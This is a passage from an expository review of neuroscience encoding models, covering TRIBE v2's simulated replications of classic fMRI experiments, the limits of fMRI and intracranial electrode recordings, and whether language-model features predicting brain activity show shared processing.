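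A model that predicts a person's brain activity well might not reflect how that person sees things. Two pictures can produce very different predicted responses and still look alike to them. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fine-tuned encoding models on people's judgments of which pictures are similar. Training on judgments from the general population brought the models closer to human perception overall, but they failed to reproduce how one person's judgments relate to another's.

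### Repeating classic experiments

Experiments usually compare conditions. To find the brain areas that respond to faces, for example, researchers subtract the response to other pictures from the response to faces, and the result is called a contrast. D'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several classic contrasts in TRIBE v2 and compared the results with real scans from the Individual Brain Charting project, whose volunteers had completed a large set of standard tasks.

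For the visual experiments, the team showed the model one picture every eight seconds, for one second each. They took the predicted response five seconds after each picture and subtracted the average for the other categories. For the language experiments, they translated French sentences into English, turned them into synthetic speech, and ran speech recognition on the result to get the timing of each word. In one of these tasks, the original volunteers had read words flashed on a screen, but the simulation used speech instead.

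| Comparison | Where the predicted response was stronger, as in people |
|---|---|
| Faces and other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places and other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies and other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters and other pictures | Visual word-form area |
| Speech and other sounds | Language areas, especially associative auditory cortex |
| Emotional and physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction, middle temporal gyrus |
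| Sentences and word lists | Left hemisphere, temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex and simple sentences | Left hemisphere, Broca's area |

This is an achievement for a model trained on films and stories, because none of its training data resembled a laboratory task with flashed pictures. One of the speech comparisons is less impressive because its scenes came from the Algonauts collection, the main source of TRIBE v2's training data. The team compared scenes with and without speech from that collection because the original film was unavailable.

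The result for pain is easy to overinterpret. In the experiment, people read about someone's emotional or physical suffering. The temporo-parietal junction is active when people think about what others believe and feel, and stories about grief or humiliation describe more beliefs and feelings than stories about a broken leg. A language model's features already distinguish the two kinds of story. TRIBE v2 could therefore predict this contrast correctly by learning that the region responds to stories about other people's thoughts.

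### Whether known findings predict new ones

D'Ascoli and colleagues chose these contrasts because they are all well established. A test made up only of true findings can show how often a model misses a real effect, but not how often it predicts one that doesn't exist.

A model can reproduce most classic findings and still be wrong about most of the new effects it reports. For example, a model that detects 80% of real effects, and reports an effect in 10% of cases where there is none, would get about eight of ten classic findings right. If a researcher used it to screen 100 new ideas, of which ten were correct, it would flag eight of the correct ideas and nine of the 90 wrong ones, so more than half of the effects it reported would be false. Classic findings also tend to be large effects, because earlier scanners would have missed smaller ones, so the model would probably detect fewer than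 80% of the subtler effects still undiscovered.

Nor does success on some classic findings guarantee success on others. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* tried three that the TRIBE v2 paper had left out:

- **Position in the visual field.** A checkerboard on the left of the screen should activate the right visual cortex, and vice versa. TRIBE v2 predicted no reliable difference between the two sides.
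- **Pitch.** Different parts of auditory cortex should prefer different frequencies. In the model, the middle half of the preferred frequencies spanned just 0.14 octaves. The same analysis found a spread of two octaves in an artificial model with a known pitch map.
- **Motion.** Moving dots should activate area MT+ more than still ones. Here the model did very well. MT+ covers 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of the points with the strongest predicted preference for motion.

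The first failure was predictable because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture. It does not average its sound features over frequency, so someone planning a simulated experiment on pitch would have had no reason to expect the second failure, given the model's design and its success with speech.

The audit also shows how a false discovery could happen. Early visual areas are organized partly by distance from the center of gaze, and researchers map this with expanding rings. TRIBE v2 showed no such map with the standard rings, but changing their size or shape produced a significant map that resembled the human one. The most likely explanation is that the altered rings changed some overall property of the image, though the audit could not identify which. A researcher who had tried only one of the altered versions might have reported that the model represents where things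 are on the screen.

Stimuli designed to maximize a prediction carry a similar risk. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the image optimized for the fusiform face area had recognizable facial features, but its predicted response was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. The face area may actually respond more strongly to this image than to real faces, or the optimization may equally have exploited an error in the model. Distinguishing the two would require scanning someone while they look at the image.

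### Testing simulated discoveries on people

Gifford and colleagues did carry out that last step in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. They wanted to know what visual areas have in common and what is unique to each. They fitted encoding models separately to eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, then used them to predict each person's responses to all 73,000 photographs in the dataset, about seven times as many as any one person had seen.

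Gifford and colleagues then searched the predictions for photographs that would raise activity in both V1 and V4, lower it in both, or raise it in one and lower it in the other. Photographs predicted to raise activity in V1 and lower it in V4 had finely detailed backgrounds, such as foliage, while those predicted to do the reverse showed objects against plain backgrounds, such as an airplane in the sky. Fine detail and isolated objects also appeared in the photographs selected from other collections, though foliage and airplanes did not always. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used an image generator to produce the simplest images that would still have the desired effect. It made uniform fine textures for V1 and small object-like shapes on a plain background for V4.

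Finally, they scanned six new people looking at the selected images. The models had predicted average activity in V1 and V4 for each of four types of image. Seven of these eight predictions held, but the images meant to raise V4 and lower V1 did not significantly raise V4. Two further predictions, about whether the two areas would have similar or different patterns of activity across their voxels, also held.

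This is much stronger evidence than a simulated replication because the predictions came first and were then tested in new people. But it concerns one of the easiest parts of the brain to model, and vision scientists already knew that V1 prefers fine detail and V4 prefers object-like shapes. The study's new claims are about how areas relate to one another. Gifford and colleagues simulated these relationships for eight areas but tested only V1 and V4 in new people.

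The one failure involved V4, where the models explained only 39% of the explainable variance on artificial images, compared with 61% in V1. With scores like these, researchers should expect some simulated findings to fail. Gifford and colleagues therefore say that discoveries made in a model need empirical validation and can't replace experiments.

### A replication without the task

Most experiments also ask people to perform a task, which is a problem for a model that treats people as passive observers. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) encountered this problem in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* when they tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment on reading charts. In the original, 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about data shown as either a bubble chart or a three-dimensional surface. The replication gave TRIBE v2 the original charts as silent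 three-second videos, with 60 matched pairs in color and 60 in grayscale.

It left out the questions because there was no straightforward way to include them. TRIBE v2 would process a written question on the screen like any other part of the picture, and a spoken question like any other speech.

The table shows the predicted response to surface charts minus the predicted response to bubble charts, for every cortical region where the original study found a difference.

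| Region | Stronger in people | Model's difference | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Color charts** | | | |
| Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.056 | Right |
| Right temporal occipital fusiform | Surface | +0.041 | Right |
| Left temporal occipital fusiform | Surface | +0.019 | Right |
| Left inferior lateral occipital | Surface | −0.030 | Wrong |
| Left superior parietal | Bubble | +0.038 | Wrong |
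| Left middle frontal | Bubble | −0.011 | Right |
| Right anterior cingulate | Bubble | −0.017 | Right |
| Right middle precentral | Bubble | −0.021 | Right |
| Left occipital pole | Bubble | −0.087 | Right |
| **Grayscale charts** | | | |
| Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.142 | Right |
| Right fusiform | Surface | +0.095 | Right |
| Left middle frontal | Surface | +0.012 | Right |
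| Right superior frontal | Surface | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Right cuneus | Bubble | −0.049 | Right |

The model got the direction right for 11 of the 14 effects (seven of eight in visual areas and four of six elsewhere). Random guessing would get 11 or more right only about 3% of the time, so the result looks good at first sight.

But that calculation treats the 14 effects as independent, and they aren't. Neighboring visual areas tend to respond together, and the same regions appear in both experiments. If the 14 effects carried only as much information as seven independent ones, a guesser would have a 23% chance of getting at least five of seven right, which is roughly that success rate. The simple rule of always choosing the surface chart also does fairly well. It gets eight of 14 effects right, and four of five for the grayscale charts, the same as TRIBE v2.

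Scoring only the direction of a difference also ignores its size. A predicted difference of 0.011 in the left middle frontal gyrus counts as much as one of 0.142 in the occipital cortex, although the model's responses to an ordinary video mostly range from −0.35 to 0.54. Nasirzadeh Orang and While could not compare sizes directly because the original study reported z-scores, which depend on how much people vary, while TRIBE v2 gives one fixed prediction for a typical viewer. The score does not penalize the model for predicting differences where people showed none, because the comparison covered only the regions where the original study had found an effect.

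The missing questions may explain why the predicted differences in frontal regions were so small. Answering a question about a chart takes working memory and a decision, and without the questions, the model had no input that would lead it to predict activity related to either. The missing questions are a less convincing explanation for the result in the left superior parietal lobule, which helps people process where things are. The model predicted a stronger response to surface charts there in both experiments, but people had responded more strongly to the color bubble charts. Its 95% confidence interval for the color charts was 0.031 to 0.047, well above zero. But the interval only measures how much the prediction varies between pairs of charts, so a narrow interval doesn't show that a human brain would respond the same way.

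## What fMRI blurs and what electrodes inside the skull add

An encoding model can only learn what its recordings contain. If two brains worked differently but produced identical scans, a model trained on those scans could not tell them apart, however many hours of data it had. How likely this is depends partly on how many neurons contribute to each number in a scan.

### How many neurons share one number

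The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons in about 500 cubic centimeters of gray matter, or about 32,000 per cubic millimeter. A voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset is 1.8 millimeters on a side, or 5.8 cubic millimeters, so one filled with gray matter contains about 190,000 neurons. Mineault and colleagues say "tens of thousands", which is too low for a full voxel. But the cortex is only about 2.5 millimeters thick, so many voxels also include white matter or fluid and contain fewer neurons.

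The units that film models predict are larger still.

| Unit | Neurons, roughly |
|---|---|
| Voxel, 0.8 millimeters on a side | 16,000 |
| Voxel, 1.8 millimeters on a side | 190,000 |
| One of 20,484 vertices, if they divided the cortex equally | 780,000 |
| One of 1,000 parcels | 16 million |

The figure for vertices overstates TRIBE v2's spatial resolution. To get a value for each vertex, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the fMRI signal within 3 millimeters of it. Where the cortex is flat, a ball of that radius contains about 67 cubic millimeters of cortex, or about 2 million neurons. The balls overlap, so each neuron contributes to almost three vertices on average. Where the cortex folds, a ball can also reach across the fold into a different area.

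fMRI blurs time even more than space. A neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a millisecond, while the scanner in the Algonauts film contest took an image every 1.49 seconds. A neuron firing ten times a second would produce about 15 spikes in that time, and a podcast host would get through about four words.

Faster scanning would have limited benefit because the blood response is slow. Vaidya and colleagues measured how much of the fMRI signal repeated when people heard the same story ten times. Most of the repeatable signal was in fluctuations that took between 10 and 100 seconds. When they fine-tuned their speech model again with only half the time points, one every four seconds, it predicted brain activity about as well as before.

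### How different circuits can produce the same scan

Suppose a voxel contains two equal groups of neurons. In one possible circuit, group A fires more when a voice's pitch rises, as in a question, and group B fires more when it falls. In another, neither group responds to pitch. The numbers are spikes per second.

| Circuit | Pitch | Group A | Group B | Voxel average | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
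| Opposed groups | Rises | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Opposed groups | Falls | 2 | 8 | 5 | −6 |
| No response to pitch | Rises | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No response to pitch | Falls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the first circuit, another brain area could tell a question from a statement by subtracting B from A. In the second, it could not. Yet the voxel average is 5 in every case, so a model that always predicted 5 would be right about both circuits. (This assumes that the blood signal follows the average firing rate, which is a simplification.)

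The accuracy score would not reveal the problem either. The voxel's average response never changes, so its noise ceiling is zero, and studies that leave out voxels with low ceilings would drop it. A model could then reach the ceiling in every other voxel without anyone noticing that it had missed how this area distinguishes questions from statements.

Neuroscientists have a good reply, which is to look at the pattern across many voxels instead of at each one separately. Neurons with similar preferences often cluster, so few voxels contain exactly equal shares of the two groups. If *p* is the share of neurons in group A, the voxel's response to rising pitch differs from its response to falling pitch by

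difference = 6(2p − 1)

A voxel with 55% of its neurons in group A responds at 5.3 to rising pitch and 4.7 to falling pitch. A neighboring voxel with 45% responds at 4.7 to rising pitch and 5.3 to falling pitch. Each difference is small, but a classifier that combines hundreds of voxels can identify whether the pitch rose or fell.

This depends on clustering. If the two groups were mixed at random among 190,000 neurons, *p* would typically differ from one half by only about 0.001. The two responses would then differ by about 0.014 spikes per second, compared with 6 in each group, and scanner noise would hide the difference.

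Pattern analysis can also show that an area carries information without revealing how. A voxel would show the same 5.3 and 4.7 if every neuron in it slightly preferred rising pitch. That circuit would be very different from one with strongly opposed groups of neurons, but fitting a model to the scans would not identify which one was present.

Smaller voxels recover finer spatial detail. Researchers who study the layers of the cortex use voxels about 0.8 millimeters wide, which contain about a twelfth as many neurons as those in the Natural Scenes Dataset. But smaller voxels give a weaker signal, and such scans usually cover only part of the brain. Even these voxels average over thousands of neurons, and the blood response is just as slow.

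### Models that fMRI cannot tell apart

Real encoding models are also hard to tell apart. Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 224 vision models with human brain data in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Many of the models predicted brain activity about equally well even though they represented pictures differently. The choice of training pictures made the most consistent difference. The researchers suspect that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible.

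The NeuroAI roadmap bases its own warning about fMRI on work by Ghislain St-Yves and colleagues, who trained networks directly on brain data. Their networks learned to predict activity in human visual cortex without the hierarchy that vision scientists usually assume, in which each area builds on the one before.

Blur is only part of the explanation. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested the method with a known right answer by replacing the brain recordings with activations from an artificial network. It then compared how well several candidate networks predicted those activations, always including one with the same architecture as the target. With no scanner or blood response to blur the data, a reliable method should easily have given that candidate the highest score. But when the target was ResNet18, linear regression scored CORnet-S, which has a different, recurrent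 architecture, above the ResNet18 candidate.

*System identification of neural systems* suggests that the sharper recordings from electrodes will not identify the right model if researchers keep comparing models by flexible regression, because a regression can combine thousands of a network's units into whatever signal it is fitted to.

Recordings of single neurons allow a stricter test of whether a network represents pictures the way the brain does. If it does, one or a few of its units should be enough to predict each neuron's responses. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) therefore limits how many units the regression can use for each neuron. In V1, a network with random weights predicted responses nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron.

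The same test would be much less informative with fMRI. A voxel's signal averages over neurons with many different preferences, so even a perfect model of those neurons might need hundreds of units to predict that signal.

### What an electrode picks up

An electrode detects electrical activity directly, without the delay of the blood response. Spatial detail improves less than people often assume.

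*The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented public example, recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast story. Surgeons had placed 8-by-8 grids of metal contacts on the surface of the brain, along with single-row strips and probes that reach deeper. The contacts on a grid are 5 or 10 millimeters apart, and a standard contact is about 2.3 millimeters across.

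The cortex directly under such a contact contains about 330,000 neurons, more than a full 1.8-millimeter voxel does. In a grid with 10-millimeter spacing, the contacts cover only about 4% of the surface the grid spans. Three of the patients had grids with extra contacts 1 millimeter across, each above about 60,000 neurons. These numbers are only a guide to scale, because an electrode picks up some of these neurons more strongly than others and also detects some activity from farther away.

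Depth probes record from places that a surface grid cannot reach, such as the hippocampus and the cortex inside folds. *Brain Treebank* (Wang, Yaari and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings from ten young patients who each had 12 to 18 of these probes. Each probe had 6 to 16 cylindrical contacts, 0.8 millimeters wide and 2 millimeters long.

The raw voltage mixes many kinds of activity, so most modelers use only its fastest fluctuations, known as high-gamma activity. They filter the voltage to keep frequencies between 70 and 200 cycles per second, then measure how large the fluctuations are at each moment:

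a(t) = √( x(t)² + x̂(t)² )

Here *x* is the filtered voltage and *x̂* is the same signal with every frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For a steady wave with a height of 3 microvolts, *a* stays at 3 while the voltage swings between 3 and −3.

High-gamma activity rises when many neurons near the contact are active together, so neuroscientists use it as a stand-in for local firing. They also think it is the part of the electrical signal that corresponds most closely to BOLD. But Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues (2024), in *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation*, found information about language in several frequency bands, including ones that a high-gamma analysis discards.

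An electrode above both groups in the pitch example would sum their activity, so it would have the same problem as the voxel if the groups fired at the same time. But suppose group A fires a tenth of a second after the sound and group B a fifth of a second later. The electrode would then record a large burst followed by a small one for rising pitch, and the reverse for falling pitch. The slow blood response would merge the two bursts, so the fMRI scans for rising and falling pitch would look almost the same.

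### Fitting a model word by word

The method for electrodes resembles the one for voxels, but electrode recordings can follow the response to each word. In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to everyday conversation. They recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings included about 50 hours of listening (289,971 words) and 50 hours of speaking (230,238 words).

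For each word, they extracted three sets of features from Whisper, an AI model that transcribes speech. Acoustic features came from its input layer, speech features from the end of the part that processes sound, and language features from the part that produces text. They compressed each set to 50 numbers. The model for electrode *e* is

yₑ(w, τ) ≈ bₑ,τ · z(w)

Here *z(w)* is the list of 50 features for word *w*, and *yₑ(w, τ)* is the activity at electrode *e* at time τ, measured from the start of the word. Each electrode and value of τ has its own weights *b*. Goldstein and colleagues varied τ in 25-millisecond steps, from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after. With 644 electrodes, three sets of features, and separate models for speaking and listening, this comes to more than 600,000 regressions.

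They computed an encoding score at each τ across words from new conversations. Plotting the scores against τ shows when an electrode's activity is most closely related to the word.

| Features | Electrodes predicted above chance, speaking | Electrodes predicted above chance, listening |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | 64 | 46 |
| Speech | 274 | 186 |
| Language | 154 | 135 |

Goldstein and colleagues reported correlations from 0.2 to 0.5 across electrodes and models, so the best explained 25% of the variance. That is impressive for unscripted conversation in a hospital room. But even the speech features predicted fewer than half of the 644 electrodes, and nobody can compute an ordinary noise ceiling because natural conversations are never repeated exactly.

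Training on a quarter of the data made little difference to the scores. The linear regression formula in the section on animal neurons suggests why. At a correlation of 0.2, the noise has 24 times the variance of the signal. A model with 50 weights would then capture about 89% of the predictable variance after training on 10,000 words, and 97% after 40,000. More hours of conversation would therefore help this model very little unless it also had richer features.

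The main advantage over fMRI is timing. Before patients spoke a word, language features predicted activity first and speech features later. After they heard a word, the order was reversed. This fits the idea that a speaker goes from meaning to sound and a listener from sound to meaning.

Unlike most fMRI datasets, these recordings also include people deciding what to say. But the model does not predict those decisions. To predict activity before a patient speaks, it must be given the features of the word the patient is about to say.

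When a person is listening, a model's success at predicting brain activity before a word starts can also be mistaken for evidence that the brain anticipated the word. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* gives a simpler explanation, which is that neighboring words are related. "Butter" often follows "peanut", so the features of "butter" can predict the brain's response to "peanut" before the listener hears "butter". In the podcast, words arrive about every third of a second, so the two seconds before any word contain about six others.

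### How much data there is

| Recordings | People | Contacts | What they did | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 9 | 1,330 | Listened to one story | 0.5 |
| Brain Treebank | 10 | 1,688 | Watched films | 4.3 |
| Conversations | 4 | 676 | Talked and listened | About 25 |
| *Friends* and films, fMRI | 4 | Whole brain | Watched in a scanner | 67.2 |

Brain Treebank is the intracranial dataset most similar to the film data used to train TRIBE. It contains 43 hours of recordings from 26 viewings of 21 Hollywood films, during which the patients heard roughly 223,000 words. Annotators corrected the transcripts by hand and marked when each word began. The patients, including a nine-year-old, chose their own films. This probably helped keep them watching, but it means that few of them saw the same film.

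Wang and colleagues modeled the response to each word with 16 features, including the volume of the sound, the number of faces on screen and how unlikely the word was, as calculated with the language model GPT-2. After they accounted for sights and sounds, 244 electrodes still showed a response to words. The brain tissue near the other electrodes may do something else, or respond to words too weakly to detect.

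The podcast dataset has become a common testing ground for encoding models, partly because it comes with tutorials. Zada and colleagues trained models on half the story and tested them on the other half. Features from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, gave the best scores overall and predicted the most electrodes. But in early auditory cortex, plain acoustic features did better at and just after the start of a word. The GPT-2 XL features scored well throughout the four-second window, while the other features peaked after the word began. This is roughly what we would expect if GPT-2 XL's features for a word also describe the words before it.

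A linear model nearly won the film contest, which used fMRI. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurrent network predicted ECoG responses to the podcast better than linear models given the same Whisper features. The paper suggests that fMRI may average out relationships that electrodes preserve. The recurrent network also had a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of its advantage.

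Modelers rarely use all the temporal detail they have. The podcast recordings contain 512 measurements a second. Ciferri and colleagues reduced this to 32, Vaidya and colleagues used 20, and *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* used 4. These rates are faster than fMRI's but far too slow to capture the millisecond timing of spikes.

### A benchmark for decoding

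Intracranial recordings have no equivalent of the Algonauts contest. *Neuroprobe* (Zahorodnii, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the closest thing, a public leaderboard based on Brain Treebank. It ranks decoders, which work in the opposite direction from encoding models. A decoder takes one second of brain activity from the start of a word and predicts a feature of the film, such as whether the sound was loud or quiet, or whether the word was a verb.

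There are 15 such questions. The score is the chance that the decoder ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a loud moment, above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, DIVER-1, averaged 0.678 when trained and tested on different parts of the same film, and a fairly simple convolutional network reached 0.669. Large pretrained models have so far performed only slightly better than small ones.

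A high rank on the benchmark would not make a model a candidate for a digital twin. DIVER-1 takes brain activity as its input, so it cannot predict how a brain would respond to a new film. The benchmark also leaves out many electrodes that are harder to decode from, since it uses at most 120 per patient, chosen because they work best for decoding.

Neuroprobe is more useful for questions about timing. Pitch was easiest to decode about 125 milliseconds after a word began, volume after about 375, and the word's grammatical role after about 625. The three peaks span about half a second, roughly a third of the time between scans in the Algonauts film data. Zahorodnii and colleagues warn that their time windows were 250 milliseconds wide and that better decoders might change the order.

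### Recording single neurons in people

The contacts described so far each sum the activity of a large group of neurons. Recording individual spikes requires much finer wires or probes. Some hospitals use depth electrodes with microwires at the tip, and a few have used Neuropixels, a probe common in animal research, during surgery on patients.

*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2024) used Neuropixels probes to record 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus, a region important for speech, while patients listened to sentences. Most sites had a dominant preference, such as for certain consonants or changes in pitch, but a substantial share of the neurons at those sites responded to something else. A voxel or a surface contact would mix their signals. The neurons' activity also predicted the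 high-frequency (high-gamma) signal at the surface, which supports using that signal as a stand-in for local firing.

*Multimodal single-neuron, intracranial EEG, and fMRI brain responses during movie watching in human patients* (Keles et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which participants watched an eight-minute excerpt from a television episode directed by Alfred Hitchcock while electrodes recorded neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and medial frontal cortex. These are among the areas that fMRI models predict worst.

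Neither dataset could support a digital twin of a whole region, because several hundred neurons are a tiny sample of even one voxel and eight minutes of film is very little data. Better recording technology alone will not close the gap soon. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record electrically at once doubles every 5.2 years, though the largest recordings in that trend come from animals. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to all 16 billion in the cortex would take about 125 years.

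### Whose brains, and which parts

Doctors implant electrodes inside the skull only for medical reasons, so almost everyone in these datasets has severe epilepsy. Researchers discard recordings made during or just after seizures, but the disease and the drugs that treat it may affect the brain at other times too. The Brain Treebank patients were aged 4 to 19, with an average age of about 12. A model trained on their recordings would describe the developing brains of children and teenagers with epilepsy, and nobody knows how well it would apply to healthy adults.

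Because doctors choose where the electrodes go, some areas get far more than others. In the conversation study, only one of the four patients had any electrodes in the right hemisphere, so Goldstein and colleagues left that side out. The study had 75 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, an important language area, but only 35 in the angular gyrus, which helps process meaning.

Electrodes cover very little of the cortex, even in a patient with many of them. The podcast patients had an average of 148 contacts each. If all of these were standard surface contacts, they would cover about 6 of the cortex's roughly 2,000 square centimeters, or 0.3%. Some contacts also can't be used for modeling. Zada and colleagues could not locate 80 of the patients' 1,330 contacts and rejected another 31 because of signal artifacts.

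Two patients rarely have an electrode contact in exactly the same place. This makes it hard to do with intracranial recordings what TRIBE v2 does with fMRI, which is to predict the average response at the same point in hundreds of brains. Neuroprobe tests whether a decoder trained on one patient works on another, and Zahorodnii and colleagues describe this as the most challenging of their three settings.

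Recording time is also limited, because doctors usually remove the electrodes after days or, at most, a few weeks. Researchers can't bring a patient back every week for years, the way the Montreal project did with its *Friends* viewers. Recording around the clock collects more data during a hospital stay, but researchers lose control over what the patient sees and hears.

### Combining scans with electrodes

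The two kinds of recording have nearly opposite weaknesses. fMRI covers the whole brain slowly, and electrodes cover a small part of it quickly. An obvious plan is to train one model on both. If *z(t)* stands for the features that a shared core computes from a film or story, the activity at electrode *i* and voxel *j* would be

eᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ · z(t)

vⱼ(t) ≈ Σₖ h(k) uⱼ · z(t − k)

where *w* and *u* are the readout weights and *h* is the slow blood response. Training would adjust the core to reduce both errors at once. Two cores that placed the same events in a different order within half a second would predict nearly the same scans, but the electrodes could show which was right.

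This would work best in brain areas with electrodes. Elsewhere, researchers would have to assume that the timing the model had learned also applied, and they would have little data to check that assumption in the large parts of the cortex where surgeons rarely implant electrodes.

Vaidya and colleagues took a first step toward this by using fMRI-tuned speech models to predict the podcast patients' recordings. Tuning improved predictions most in auditory cortex, where activity can change quickly. Predictions tended to improve with the number of tuning stories for 176 of the 219 electrodes that the original speech model already predicted reasonably well. But Vaidya and colleagues did not use the electrode recordings to tune the features. They leave joint training to future work and say it will need larger datasets.

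The Hitchcock recordings would suit a small trial of this, because 11 of the 20 participants also watched the excerpt in an fMRI scanner before their operations. Researchers can compare the two kinds of signal within each of those people, without assuming that different brains work alike.

No intracranial model is yet a digital twin of the human brain. The best encoding models predict activity at some electrodes in language areas fairly well, but each covers only a small part of the cortex, chosen for medical reasons, and the readouts fitted to one patient's electrodes do not work for another's. A twin of a single well-sampled region, such as the auditory cortex, is a more realistic goal. It would have to predict responses to new sounds with accuracy close to a measured noise ceiling. Measuring that ceiling requires patients to hear some of the sounds more than once, and the podcast recordings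 include no such repeats.

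## Whether predicting language areas shows shared thinking

Better recordings would make an encoding model more accurate, but they would not settle whether an accurate model has anything in common with a person's thinking. Language is the best area in which to study this question because people have spent many hours in scanners listening to stories, and AI models now use language about as fluently as people do.

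### From word maps to language models

In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) scanned seven people as they listened to more than two hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They described each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common English words. "Month" and "week" occur near similar words, so their lists of numbers correlate at 0.74, while the lists for "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22. A linear regression on these lists predicted responses in many parts of the cortex to a new ten-minute story.

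The regression weights also mapped which topics each area responds to. Participants shared about four dimensions of meaning. The main dimension ran from words about people and social life to words about touch, places, numbers and appearance. Huth and colleagues included word rate and speech sounds in the regression to avoid attributing their effects to meaning.

When each word has a fixed set of numbers, "bank" has the same numbers in a story about a river as in one about a robbery. Researchers later switched to the activations of language models, which change with the surrounding words. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) measured how much bigger models help, using fMRI data from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. Making the language model ten times larger raised the average prediction score by about 4.4%, with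 no further gain beyond roughly 30 billion parameters. Using ten times as many training stories raised it by 122%.

Antonello and colleagues also concluded that if an encoding model accurately predicts responses to a range of new stimuli, it "must use similar representations to the brain".

### The case for shared processing

A common, bolder version of this inference is that language models and brains process language alike because the models' features predict brain activity. The evidence for it goes beyond high prediction scores. The language model learned from text, without any brain data, yet a linear readout of its features can predict a voxel's activity. In an experiment led by Greta Tuckute, sentences selected by an encoding model raised and lowered brain activity as predicted. Merlin and Toneva found that training models to predict brain activity badly also made them worse at language.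 In intracranial recordings, a speech model's features matched the order of brain activity, from sound to meaning in listeners and from meaning to sound in speakers. Chance can't explain all of this, so language models and brains must have something in common.

*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that a model that closely resembles the brain should predict its activity, so a model that fails to do so is not equivalent to the brain. But a model that predicts well isn't necessarily equivalent either, because it can succeed for other reasons. Suppose that 95% of models that process language as the brain does would reach a certain score, and so would 80% of models that don't. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, reaching that score would raise the probability that a model processes language as the brain does from 50% to only 54%.

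### Simpler explanations

One of the most influential papers in this field (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. It reported that GPT-2 XL explained all of the explainable variance in one set, and that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same recordings and found two problems.

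The first was leakage between training and test data. Brain responses that are close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel responds to four sentences of a passage at 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. If only the third sentence is in the test set, averaging the other three responses gives a prediction of 1.03 without using any information about the words. The 2021 paper had shuffled sentences so that the same passage could appear in both sets. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. On the shuffled data, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held out whole passages, the baseline's score dropped to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

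The second problem remained after they had fixed the first. They tested how much of GPT-2 XL's success simple features could account for, such as a sentence's position in the passage and the number of words in it. If R² is the share of variance explained, the overlap is

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT

For example, if GPT-2 XL explains 4.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5% and the two together explain 4.1%, GPT-2 XL adds only 0.6 percentage points to what the simple features explain. The simple features would then account for 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explains.

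| What people read or heard | People | Covered by closeness in time, shuffled test | Covered by simple features, whole passages held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Single sentences, electrodes | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For the short passages, the simple features included GloVe, which gives each word a list of numbers regardless of context, much like Huth and colleagues' lists. Position and word rate alone were enough for the other two datasets. They also accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, could predict. Some researchers had taken the untrained model's success as a sign that the transformer design is brain-like. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, had already found a simpler cause.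 Even random features give a word similar numbers each time it appears, and the brain also responds similarly to repeated words.

The link with next-word prediction also disappeared once Hadidi and colleagues compared only models that use context. This seriously weakens the 2021 paper's conclusions, but it weakens the field's less. Of the 28 studies in Hadidi and colleagues' review that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. All three datasets are small by current standards, which puts large models at a disadvantage, and studies with longer stories often do find a link with next-word prediction. A sentence's position can also reflect its meaning, since the last sentence of a passage tends to serve a different purpose from the first. GPT-2 XL also explained very little of the story recordings, so "nearly 100%" of what it explained is still a small amount.

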